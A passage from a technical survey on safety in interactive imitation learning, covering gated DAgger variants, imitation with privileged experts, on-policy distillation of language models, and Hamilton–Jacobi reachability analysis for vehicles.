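An experiment on a simulated pendulum tested the two conditions separately. A run failed if the pendulum reached a state from which the expert could no longer bring it to rest. The six-round training process was repeated 30 times. There were no failures with the variance condition alone (χ = 0.001), but there were some with the distance condition alone, at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. The stricter τ reduced failures but slowed learning.

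The distance rule failed because a badly trained network sometimes matches the expert's action by chance. Maps of the pendulum's states showed patches of such agreement far from the training data, often in dangerous regions. The rule let the learner act in these patches, although there was no evidence that the agreement would last. The variance rule kept the learner close to states that the expert had already labelled. On HalfCheetah, with 100 repetitions per setting, the variance rule also produced better learners than the distance rule for the same loss of combined reward.

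Unfamiliarity is a useful warning only if the expert keeps away from danger, so that familiar states are mostly safe and unfamiliar ones are more likely to be close to failure. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold at bottlenecks. If every demonstration passes through a narrow gap between two parked cars, the gap is familiar to the learner, but an error of a few centimetres still damages the car.

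### HG-DAgger leaves the decision to a person

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches the learner and takes control when they see it enter an unsafe state. The expert drives until the situation is safe again, then hands control back. The method records labels only during these recoveries. The expert relies on their own judgement of which states are safe, with no numerical threshold for taking over.

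Kelly and colleagues tested this with a car weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road, with one roughly every 30 metres. All methods started from the same clone, trained on 10,000 labels, and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies improved faster and more steadily than those of DAgger or cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the human controlled a smaller share of the steps. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay made the labels worse.

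They also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car throughout, while the expert used a second steering wheel and set of pedals. In tests of the finished policies, the clone had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. The reported rates imply that the clone and DAgger's policy each drove about a kilometre. A policy that crashes once per kilometre on average would still complete a kilometre without a crash 37% of the time, so HG-DAgger's lack of collisions is weak evidence. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data limits the statistical significance of their results.

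The human takeovers also provided a way to set a threshold for an automatic gate. The learner was an ensemble of networks, and their disagreement was recorded whenever the expert took over. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of these values, since the late takeovers involved policies most like the final one. In simulation, the finished policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started in states where disagreement was below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures when it started above it.

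The threshold clearly separates safer from more dangerous starting states, although some drives from the safer states still ended in a collision. A gate might have prevented some of these collisions by reacting later in the drive, but Kelly and colleagues did not use the threshold this way.

### ThriftyDAgger's budget for interruptions

One person cannot watch many robots closely. ThriftyDAgger therefore lets the robot ask for help and sets its thresholds from the share of time steps at which the person is willing to be interrupted. It uses two signals. Novelty is the variance of an ensemble's actions, much as in EnsembleDAgger. Risk is the estimated probability that the robot will not complete its task from the current state, with a discount for slow progress. The person takes over if

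novelty > δ or risk > β.

(This β is a risk threshold, not DAgger's mixing probability.) With a budget of 1%, the most novel 1% of the states visited so far exceed δ, and the riskiest 1% exceed β. The person hands back control when the robot's action is close to theirs and the risk has fallen below its median. The stricter condition for handing back prevents control from switching back and forth near a single threshold. LazyDAgger, an earlier successor to SafeDAgger, also used separate thresholds for this reason.

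Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, introduced the risk signal because neither novelty nor distance from the expert's action shows how much precision a state requires. A gripper moving through empty space can deviate a long way without harm, while the same deviation ruins a grasp. In their main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. All methods started with 30 demonstrations, and the interactive ones then trained for 10,000 steps. The human effort in this table is the average per successful training episode:

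| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone | Success with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

SafeDAgger did no better here than behavior cloning, although it had produced a perfect driver in its own simulator tests. ThriftyDAgger's success rate fell from 73% to 49% without either the novelty or the risk signal.

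ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often but needed the most human actions. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden as the number of takeovers times the sum of the switching delay and the length of a takeover. On the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger burdens the person less than HG-DAgger only if the switching delay is longer than about 38 time steps. This measure leaves out the effort of watching the robot constantly, which only HG-DAgger requires.

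That effort mattered when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for both HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. Participants could also play a card-matching game between requests. They found 33 pairs with ThriftyDAgger, 21 with LazyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger, but could not play when using HG-DAgger because they had to keep watching the robots.

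The gate also worked on a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10 and the behavior-cloned policy in none. With human help, ThriftyDAgger's and HG-DAgger's policies succeeded every time.

A budget for interruptions does not limit danger. If 5% of the states a learner visits are dangerous and the risk threshold selects 1%, then at least four-fifths of the dangerous states are below it. The novelty signal may catch some of these, but it has a similar quota. (In the ring experiment, novelty triggered switches at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the nominal budget.)

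ThriftyDAgger's "risk" includes the chance of not finishing the task, so even a safely parked car has a high risk. Before the gate can work, ThriftyDAgger runs the cloned policy to collect data for the risk estimate and the thresholds. On a vehicle, those first runs would need some other protection.

### TubeDAgger and the expert's usual path

Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, base their gate on where the expert normally goes. Before training, they run the expert repeatedly from slightly different starting states. For each time step they compute an ellipsoid meant to contain all the states the expert could reach at that moment, with a stated statistical confidence (80% in their experiments). The sequence of ellipsoids is the reach-tube. The expert takes over if

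distance of the state from the tube's centre > β₊ × the tube's radius at that time,

with distances scaled to the shape of the ellipsoid. The learner gets control back when the distance falls below a smaller multiple, β₋. With β₊ = 0.8 and β₋ = 0.5, the expert takes over when the state is 80% of the way to the tube's surface and drives until it is within 50%. The learner may choose different actions from the expert's as long as it stays inside.

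The experiments used simulated robots and pendulums, with trained neural networks as experts. On HalfCheetah, control switched an average of 84 times with TubeDAgger before the learner could do the task alone, compared with 536 times with LazyDAgger and 109 with EnsembleDAgger. A second table in the appendix gives much lower numbers for the same quantity (31, 316 and 66), so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the difference. TubeDAgger's final HalfCheetah policy earned less reward (9,135) than LazyDAgger's (10,197) or EnsembleDAgger's (10,790). On a double pendulum, TubeDAgger's policy earned the most.

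The paper presents the method as needing no tuning for each environment, and the method was less sensitive to its thresholds than LazyDAgger over much of the range tested. But with β₊ = 1 and β₋ = 0.9, one version of the method had a negative average reward on HalfCheetah, compared with 7,338 with β₊ = 0.8 and β₋ = 0.5.

The reach-tube describes the expert's behaviour, so a state outside it may still be safe, such as a free neighbouring lane that the expert never uses. States inside the tube are safe only if the tube does not overlap the failure set, which Lemmel and colleagues suggest as an optional check. This check differs from computing the states from which failure can be forced, because the tube does not include the worst the learner or the environment could do.

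The method also requires each new run to be aligned in time with the expert's runs, which Lemmel and colleagues name as a limitation. If a car waits ten seconds at an obstacle that was not there in the expert's runs, the gate compares all its later positions with the wrong ellipsoids.

### When the gate misses or the expert is too late

Suppose an engineer plans 200 training rollouts, and 10% of them, or 20, would become unsafe without help. A gate that misses 5% of these 20 lets through one failure on average. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one failure is about 64%, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

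If the gate catches the other 19 rollouts but the expert takes over too late in one out of ten, the engineer should expect another 1.9 failures, or 2.9 in total. To have a 95% chance of completing all 200 rollouts without a failure, the engineer would need a gate that misses no more than about 0.26% of the dangerous ones, even if the expert always succeeds. Showing with 95% confidence that a gate is this good would require testing it in nearly 1,200 dangerous situations without a miss.

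The published evidence falls well short of showing that handing control back to the expert makes DAgger's training safe. Most of the experiments report the reward during training or the quality of the finished policy, and Kelly and colleagues counted collisions only after training. In EnsembleDAgger's pendulum test, which did count failures during training, none occurred in 180 runs with the variance rule. If these runs are treated as independent, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.7%. At that rate, 200 further runs would produce more than three failures on average.

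A gate can also detect every dangerous state and still act too late. The pendulum had states from which the expert could not recover, and a car can be too close to a wall to brake or turn in time. The gate has to hand control back before the system reaches such a state, but none of the signals used here measures how close the system is to one.

People need extra time to notice the problem and respond. At 30 metres per second, a car pointing 2 degrees off the road's direction moves sideways by about a metre every second. If the barrier is one metre away, a driver who needs a second to react takes over as the car hits it. Kelly and colleagues state that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to unsafe situations. Having the robot ask for help does not always avoid the problem, because a car in moving traffic may not be able to stop and wait, as a robot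 arm often can. The arms in ThriftyDAgger's three-robot study waited for an average of 26 time steps.

Earlier takeovers give the expert more time to correct an error, but they also remove some of the experience that makes DAgger useful. For example, a driver who always takes over after 10 centimetres of drift never records how to recover from 50 centimetres. With τ = 0, DropoutDAgger gives the expert permanent control and becomes behaviour cloning. TubeDAgger deteriorates in the same way if its tube is too narrow.

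The learner may still drift that far after deployment, when the expert is no longer watching. In the ring experiment, the gate made ThriftyDAgger's policy reliable when a person was available, with success in all 20 attempts, but the policy alone succeeded in only 73 of 100.

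## Does it help if the expert is a program instead of a person?

A program is usually a better source of labels than a person. It computes the right action from the state, so it doesn't need feedback from the steering wheel. It also labels similar states consistently and can label a million of them. If the vehicle is simulated too, the learner can crash any number of times during training without causing damage. Ross and colleagues' Mario planner and Zhang and Cho's racing program both had these advantages.

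The expert may be a script, an MPC controller or a larger trained model. Engineers who already have such a program train a learner from it mainly to save money, because the learner can use cheaper sensors or run on a smaller computer. But the program may output poor actions in states its designers never considered, and it often relies on information that the learner will not have.

### An MPC expert on a dirt track

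In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (2017), Pan, Cheng and colleagues used DAgger on a real one-fifth-scale car that weighed 22 kilograms and drove around an oval dirt track about 3 metres wide. The expert was an MPC controller that planned the next two seconds of driving fifty times a second. It located the car with satellite positioning and an inertial sensor, which together cost more than $6,000. The learner was a neural network that set steering and throttle from one camera and wheel-speed sensors, which together cost less than $500.

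Pan and colleagues chose a controller because people label badly without feeling the car respond, especially on dirt. They also extended DAgger's theory to steering angles by measuring how far the learner's action is from the expert's, instead of counting the actions that differ. Suppose that changing one action by a small amount, with the expert in control afterwards, changes the total cost by at most C times that amount. Then

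J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + C × D,

where D is the expected distance between the learner's and the expert's actions, added up over the learner's own run. C has the same role as u in the original theorem and is likewise very large at the edge of a cliff. Pan and colleagues assume that C is moderate for their controller, because it replans constantly, but they do not prove it.

Both methods started with 3,000 samples, or one minute of the controller's driving. Cloning then received more samples of the controller's driving. DAgger received up to three further runs, in which the controller acted at each step with a probability of 60%, 36% and 21% respectively. Each finished policy drove three one-minute test runs. The controller averaged 6.05 metres per second.

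| Training samples | Cloning: share of run completed | Cloning: average speed (m/s) | DAgger: share of run completed | DAgger: average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% | 4.97 | – | – |
| 6,000 | 51% | 6.02 | 100% | 6.02 |
| 9,000 | 53% | 5.79 | 100% | 5.89 |
| 12,000 | 69% | 5.95 | 100% | 6.07 |

The clone trained on the least data stayed on the track because it had learned the throttle badly and drove slowly. The clones trained on more data reached the controller's speed and crashed. DAgger's policies completed all nine of their test runs at that speed, but even if all nine had come from one policy, they would be too few to rule out a crash rate as high as 28% per minute.

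The program did not make training safe. A person stood by with a remote control, stopped the runs that were about to end in a crash, and left those runs out of the data. The soft plastic tubes along the track also helped. Pan and colleagues note that one bad decision could damage the car and lead to weeks of repairs, so running the car was still risky even though the program made labels easy to get.

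### Advice in states the expert was not designed for

Suppose a script steers back towards the centreline by 10 degrees for every metre of offset. This works within a lane. But if the learner drifts three metres onto wet grass at full speed, the script's label is 30 degrees, which would spin the car. The script never gets that far off course when it drives, so behaviour cloning never trains on the bad label. DAgger does, because it trains the learner on the script's labels for states the learner reaches. In an F1Tenth racing experiment, a scripted expert made DAgger worse than behaviour cloning.

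A planner recalculates from every state, but it can only use what its model includes. The Mario planner could simulate the game exactly, which few planners for physical robots can do. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025), the expert for a four-legged robot was an MPC planner that modeled the robot as only a position and a heading. The learner received 92 numbers, including joint positions and foot contacts. For a given position and heading, the planner would give the same command whether the robot stood firmly or was about to fall over.

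*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) tested learning from an expert that gives bad advice. The learner had to cross a grid with rivers of lava, and the expert's labels near the goal were random actions. The score of pure imitation methods, including cloning and DAgger, fell from 0.88 to 0.02 out of 1. This is an extreme case because every successful run must pass through the area with useless labels.

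### Steering around an obstacle the learner cannot see

An expert can also give perfect advice that the learner has no way to follow. Suppose a fallen tree lies just beyond the crest of a hill and blocks the middle of the road, with room to pass on both sides. The expert has the tree's exact position and steers towards the wider gap. In half of the cases this is on the left (steering −0.3) and in the other half on the right (+0.3). The learner's camera shows the same empty crest every time. If the learner answers with steering a, its expected squared error is

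½(a + 0.3)² + ½(a − 0.3)² = a² + 0.09.

The error is lowest at a = 0, so training produces a policy that drives straight at the tree. Always steering left would be safe, but its error is twice as high, at 0.18. More demonstrations don't help, because they only make the average more exact. DAgger doesn't help at the crest either, since half of the expert's labels there are still left and half are right. Once the tree is in view, DAgger can teach the learner to swerve, if there is still room.

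Weihs and colleagues call this mismatch the imitation gap. They proved that a learner that can represent any policy based on its own observations learns the average of the expert's policy over all the situations that look the same to it. If the learner outputs probabilities instead of a single steering angle, it steers left half the time and right the other half. That is safe if it commits to one side, but if it chooses again at every step, it weaves and may still hit the tree.

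In a simple example from the paper, the learner stands in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The learner can see only one square ahead, so it should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. With 10 squares on each side, this takes 19 steps on average. A learner that imitates the expert gets labels that point left and right equally often, so it wanders at random until it sees an end, and it needs about 91 steps to reach the goal.

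The gap comes from the difference in information between the expert and the learner, and a limited view alone is not enough to cause it. In a maze test in *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for the imitation gap in driving, a clone with a partial view quickly learned the best policy for that view when its expert had the same view, but never learned to explore when its expert had a full view. Weihs and colleagues also found that learners did much worse when the expert could see even slightly further than they could.

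The expert's extra sensors do no harm if the learner can infer what they measure. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the camera image showed where the car was on the track and the wheel sensors measured its speed, so the learner didn't need satellite positioning. Without the wheel speeds, the learner copied the controller less accurately.

### Remedies for the imitation gap

The simplest remedy is to let the expert see only what the learner sees, but this gives up much of the benefit of a privileged expert. Most proposed methods keep the privileged expert and change how the learner uses it.

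Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, relies on imitation mainly where the learner is able to imitate the expert. It trains an auxiliary policy only by imitation, from the learner's observations. Where this policy's output is at distance d from the expert's, the imitation loss gets the weight e^(−αd), and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) gets the rest. At the crest, the auxiliary policy can do no better than 50% left and 50% right, so d = ln 2. With α = 4, for example, imitation has a weight of 1/16, so the learner finds out how to avoid the tree mostly by trial and error.

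In one test, the best reward could be behind any of several doors, the rest carried a penalty, and the expert always opened the right one. Pure imitation scored −0.59 and reinforcement learning alone scored 0, while ADVISOR scored 1 by learning the code for a separate, safe door. In a realistic indoor simulator, ADVISOR reached its destination in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. When the task was to find a particular kind of object, reinforcement learning did slightly better than ADVISOR (31.6% against 29.9%). ADVISOR also did well despite the random advice near the lava, scoring 0.94, but it scored only 0.31 in a similar grid with walls. Its drawback for vehicles is that the learner has to fail many times to learn from rewards, so training belongs in a simulator.

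Memory can help if the learner's observations gradually reveal the missing information. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with five levers, one of which was correct for the whole episode. The expert knew which lever was correct, but the learner received only an unreliable hint after each pull. The learner could remember all its pulls and hints.

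The clone often kept pulling its first lever and was right one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls. In the demonstrations, an earlier pull was good evidence of the correct lever because the expert had made it, but the clone treated its own random first pull as equally good evidence. Researchers have seen self-driving policies similarly repeat their last steering or braking action. Training on the learner's own runs solved the problem whenever the hints contained any information, while the clone succeeded only at certain noise levels. This is an advantage for DAgger, but Swamy and colleagues' theory requires that early mistakes be recoverable, and a car can't recover from hitting the tree.

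*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) deals with useful behaviour that the expert never shows, such as slowing down before a crest to look. Its method combines the demonstrations with the engineer's prior estimate of the penalty for exploring, so someone must be able to specify that estimate.

### On-policy distillation of language models

Large language models are now common as automated experts. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the output of a teacher model, which is usually larger. Both generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A student trained only on the teacher's text has the same problem as a behaviour clone, because after an early mistake it has to continue a text unlike any it was trained on. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token.

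Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, took this idea explicitly from imitation learning with an interactive expert. A training step in their method, generalized knowledge distillation, works as follows:

1. With probability λ, the student writes answers to a batch of prompts. Otherwise the batch comes from a fixed collection of texts.
2. At every position in these texts, the teacher computes a probability for each possible next token.
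3. The training algorithm adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The text so far corresponds to the state in DAgger, and the next token to the action. But a DAgger expert returns one action, while the teacher returns a probability for every token. DAgger also keeps all earlier data, while this method generates new text at each step and does not store it. The Follow-The-Leader argument therefore does not carry over directly. The most important difference for safety is that a student can write a bad sentence during training without damaging anything.

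Agarwal and colleagues distilled a model with 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. With λ = 1, the students improved more than with the usual distillation methods: 2.1 times as much in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

In October 2025, the company Thinking Machines published *On-Policy Distillation*, which names DAgger as an inspiration and scores each token by comparing the probabilities the student and teacher give it. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the penalty is ln(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. Each penalty ignores the token's later consequences. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls such token-level training myopic.

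In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong approach but not on the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. DAgger has the same weakness after a fall from a cliff, when the expert's actions become easy to copy.

The best-known figures on computation come from the Qwen3 Technical Report. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a student scored 55.0% after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own replication, Thinking Machines raised a student's score from 60% to 70% and estimated that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than training on more of the teacher's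 text. To make this estimate, it extrapolated how far the extra text would have raised the score.

Privileged information causes trouble here too. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher's prompt also contains the solution. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, proved that under the usual loss, the best possible student averages the teacher's answers over everything the hidden text might contain. Weihs and colleagues had the same result. When Hossain and colleagues cut off failed attempts partway and let the model continue, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution in its prompt and 37% without it. For attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%.

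Standard self-distillation improved a model with 1.7 billion parameters by 3.05 percentage points, but one with 8 billion by only 0.14. Hossain and colleagues then trained only on attempts whose final answer was correct, which gave gains of 3.2 to 3.8 points at every size. Hidden information may not be the whole explanation, since 62% of the smallest model's original training attempts hit the length limit before giving an answer. The same filter would work poorly for a vehicle, because it would discard the failed runs that show where recoveries are needed.

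Other experiments suggest more directly that the difference in information between teacher and student causes the harm. *DOPD* (2026) gave extra information to only one of the two models and found a small gain early in training, then a decline. *DAPD* (2026) reduced the harm by giving the student's side a complete answer as well. For coding agents, *SWE-OPD* (2026) avoids the difference by giving the teacher and student the same task description, earlier responses and tool outputs.

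All of these results concern performance and cost, not safety. A few studies do measure safety, although for a language model that mostly means refusing harmful requests. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled a safety-trained model into an ordinary one of the same size. The student resisted attacks better when the teacher scored the student's own text than when the student learned from the teacher's text. Learning from the teacher's text could leave the student less resistant to attacks than standard safety training would.

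The teacher's advice can also fail on unfamiliar text, just as a script's advice fails on wet grass. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that when a student has begun an unsafe answer, the teacher's guidance breaks down later in that answer, even though the teacher was prompted to refuse.

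## How does reachability analysis find the states from which failure can be forced?

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis uses a dynamics model to calculate in advance the states from which a vehicle's failure cannot be prevented. It needs no expert or demonstrations. The gates that hand control to an expert during training did not measure how close a vehicle was to these states.

### Braking for a wall

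Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v²/(2a) metres, which here is 100/10 = 10 metres. If the driver starts braking less than 10 metres from the wall, the car hits it.

Now suppose a disturbance, such as a gust from behind, can cancel up to 1 m/s² of the braking. In the worst case, the car brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 100/8 = 12.5 metres to stop. A driver who brakes fully from 11 metres away will stop in time if the air is calm, but not if the gust blows throughout. Reachability analysis classifies 11 metres as unsafe because the disturbance can force a crash from there whatever the driver does.

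Qiu and colleagues prove that this subtraction works more generally, as long as the disturbance adds to the control and the control enters the equations of motion linearly. If the control can reach at most ū and the disturbance at most d̄, the worst case is the same as having no disturbance and a control limited to ū − d̄. But this doesn't determine which control to use. A car facing a wall should brake, while one approaching a parked lorry might do better to swerve, and the right direction to swerve depends on its position, heading and speed.

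### A game between the controller and the disturbance

Reachability analysis treats the problem as a game with two players. The controller chooses u, for instance the steering or braking, and the disturbance chooses d within a fixed bound. An analytical model gives the rate at which the state x changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u, d).

The disturbance stands for everything the controller does not decide, such as wind, another vehicle or errors in the model. A function l(x) measures the distance to the failure set. It is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. For the car, l is the distance to the wall.

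The score of a run is the smallest value that l takes between the present time t and the end of the horizon, T. The controller maximises this score and the disturbance minimises it. The value function V(x, t) is the score when both play perfectly from state x:

V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of the smallest l(x(s)) for t ≤ s ≤ T.

The backward reachable tube is the set of all states with V ≤ 0, from which the worst disturbance can force failure. From any other state, the controller can always avoid failure until time T.

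For the car, with p metres to the wall and a horizon long enough to stop, V = p − v²/8. At 10 metres per second, V is 2.5 at a distance of 15 metres, 0 at 12.5 metres and −1.5 at 11 metres. With a horizon of only one second, a car at this speed is in the tube only when the wall is within 8 metres, the distance it travels in a second of weakened braking. The car stops after 2.5 seconds, so extending the horizon beyond that doesn't change V. Ciftci and colleagues note that V typically stops changing once the horizon is long enough, and they use this final V, which depends only on the state.

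*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), explains two choices in this set-up. First, the tube includes failures at any time up to T, whereas a backward reachable set includes only failures at exactly time T. The set would therefore miss a vehicle that drove through a thin fence and was clear of it by time T. Second, the disturbance can respond to the controller's action at the same instant, although it cannot foresee later actions. This accounts for the worst possible gust for each action a driver might choose, even though real wind does not react to the driver.

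Scoring states by their distance from a crash gives the controller more information than recording only whether a crash occurs. The score measures how much distance is left, and its slope shows which action would increase it.

### The equation for the value function

The rule behind V is easiest to see in discrete time. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write it as

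V(x, k) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(x′, k + 1) },

where x′ is the state one step after x. The closest approach to failure happens either now or later, so V is the smaller of the present distance and the best that the controller can secure from the next step onwards. At the final step there is no later, so V = l.

In continuous time the same rule becomes a variational inequality, a condition in which the smaller of two expressions must be zero:

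min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

The symbol ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state. H is the Hamiltonian:

H(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u, d).

The gradient ∇V gives the rate at which V changes with each component of the state. Its product with f is the rate at which V changes because the vehicle moves, and H is this rate under the best control and the worst disturbance.

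If the second expression is zero, V equals l, so the vehicle is as close to failure now as it will ever be. If the first expression is zero, the closest approach lies in the future, and V stays constant until then if both players choose perfectly. Neither expression can be negative, because V never exceeds the present distance and never falls when both players choose perfectly.

The car satisfies this condition at 12.5 metres and 10 metres per second. V has settled, so ∂V/∂t = 0. An extra metre of distance raises V by 1, and an extra metre per second of speed lowers it by v/4 = 2.5, so the gradient is (1, −2.5). The distance shrinks by 10 metres per second, and the speed changes at the rate −b + d, where b is the braking. V therefore changes at the rate

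−10 + 2.5(b − d).

The controller maximizes this with b = 5, and the disturbance minimizes it with d = 1, which gives −10 + 2.5 × 4 = 0, as the condition requires. If the driver brakes at only 4 m/s² during the gust, V falls at 2.5 metres per second and the car enters the tube.

The same calculation gives both the safest control and the most dangerous disturbance at every state:

u* = the u that maximises the smallest possible ∇V · f, and d* = the d that minimises ∇V · f in response.

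For Ciftci and colleagues' wheeled robot, the control and the disturbance affect only the turning rate, so the best choice for each depends only on the sign of V's derivative with respect to heading. If V rises as the robot turns left, the safest control, u*, is a full left turn, and the worst disturbance, d*, pushes fully to the right. Where the derivative is zero, neither choice immediately affects V, and Qiu and colleagues found many such states in their map of a similar robot's surroundings. A safety filter uses u* to override a policy, and some disturbance-injection methods use d* to make demonstrations more dangerous.

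### What the guarantee covers

From any state outside the tube, a control exists that keeps the system safe against every disturbance within the bound, including untested ones. A cloned policy may not apply that control, so it can still steer into the tube.

The guarantee also depends on accurate inputs to the calculation. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, point out that it no longer holds once the real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound. If ice cancels 2 m/s² of the car's braking instead of 1, a driver who brakes at 12.5 metres hits the wall at 5 metres per second. The measured state must also be accurate. If a sensor reports 12.5 metres when the true distance is 11.5, the car can hit the wall at nearly 3 metres per second even though the gust stayed within its bound. The guarantee also doesn't cover obstacles missing from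 the failure set.

A very large bound would make such surprises less likely but would also shrink the safe set. If the disturbance can cancel 4 of the car's 5 m/s² of braking, the car has to start braking 50 metres from the wall, and if it can cancel all 5, no distance is safe.

Akametalu and colleagues prove that the bound on the disturbance only has to hold at the boundary of the safe set, provided the controller uses u* there. A gust that exceeds the bound while the car is still 100 metres from the wall does no harm if the wind is back within the bound by the time the driver has to brake.

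According to Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, {V ≤ 0} is exactly the unsafe set only if the failure set includes its own edge and the velocities that the disturbance can produce have no gaps between them. In their counterexample, the disturbance can push left or right at full strength but cannot stop pushing. Under the standard theorem, it should be able to steer a moving point onto one particular spot, but it cannot, because it would have to cancel the control exactly, which is impossible when the control is zero. The error affects only states where V is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues say practitioners need not worry about it.

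### The cost of a grid

For most vehicles, V has no short formula, so solvers compute it numerically. The standard solver divides the state space into a grid and stores one value per grid point. It starts at the final time, where V = l, and works backwards in small steps. At each step it estimates the gradient from neighbouring points, computes H and updates every value. If an update would raise a value, the solver keeps the old one, because a longer horizon can't make the vehicle safer.

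The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which researchers call the curse of dimensionality. With 101 points per dimension and 8 bytes per value, the storage is:

| Dimensions | Values | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 82 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | 104 million | 0.8 gigabytes |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 8.5 terabytes |

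Ciftci and colleagues solved the three-dimensional case for their wheeled robot in about 17 seconds. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of values, six dimensions would take about 200 days. Qiu and colleagues put the method's limit at five or six dimensions, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts it at typically fewer than six.

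Vehicle models reach this limit quickly. A car's position and heading take up three dimensions, and its speed and steering angle add two more. A second car with the same variables brings the total to ten.

Faster hardware only slightly raises the number of dimensions that reachability analysis can handle. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a three-dimensional game between two aircraft in about 0.1 seconds, using 101 grid points per dimension and one workstation graphics card. This is about 170 times as fast as Ciftci and colleagues' calculation, although the problems and the hardware differ. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of values by 101, so even a speed-up of this size allows only about one more dimension. In four dimensions, their solver took 0.22 seconds with 51 points per dimension and 0.016 seconds with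 31. Above four dimensions, Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods.

The speed is still useful because a solver that takes a fraction of a second can recompute the tube when conditions change. Engineers have usually computed the tube once, before the vehicle sets off, so it is out of date as soon as the road becomes slippery.

Even on a grid, the guarantee is only as accurate as the numerical calculation. With 31 points along 60 metres of road, neighbouring points are 2 metres apart, almost as much as the 2.5-metre difference between stopping in 10 metres and in 12.5. In Weekly and Bayen's four-dimensional tests, switching to lower-precision arithmetic changed the classification of up to 0.1% of the cells. They advise treating a thin band along the tube's edge as uncertain.

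### Splitting the problem into smaller ones

Choosing different variables can sometimes reduce the number of dimensions without changing the solution. Two aircraft, each with a position and a heading, have six state variables, but whether they collide depends only on their relative position and the difference in their headings, which together take three variables.

Decomposition also reduces computation, by splitting the equations of motion into smaller parts. If a six-dimensional system splits into two self-contained three-dimensional parts, the solver needs about 2 million values instead of a trillion. Bansal and colleagues describe a way to solve the parts separately and combine the results, even when the parts share some states, controls or disturbances. It produced exact tubes for quadrotor models with six and ten dimensions. The method keeps the full formal guarantee, but it works only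 for systems whose equations can be split this way.

When the parts cannot be fully separated, engineers can treat one of the connecting variables as an extra disturbance. For example, the car's braking might vary between 4 and 5 m/s² with the temperature of its tyres. Tracking the temperature would add a dimension, so engineers can instead assume the worst temperature at every moment, which gives a stopping distance of 12.5 metres in still air. The guarantee still holds, but the safe set is smaller because this assumption is too cautious when the tyres are warm.

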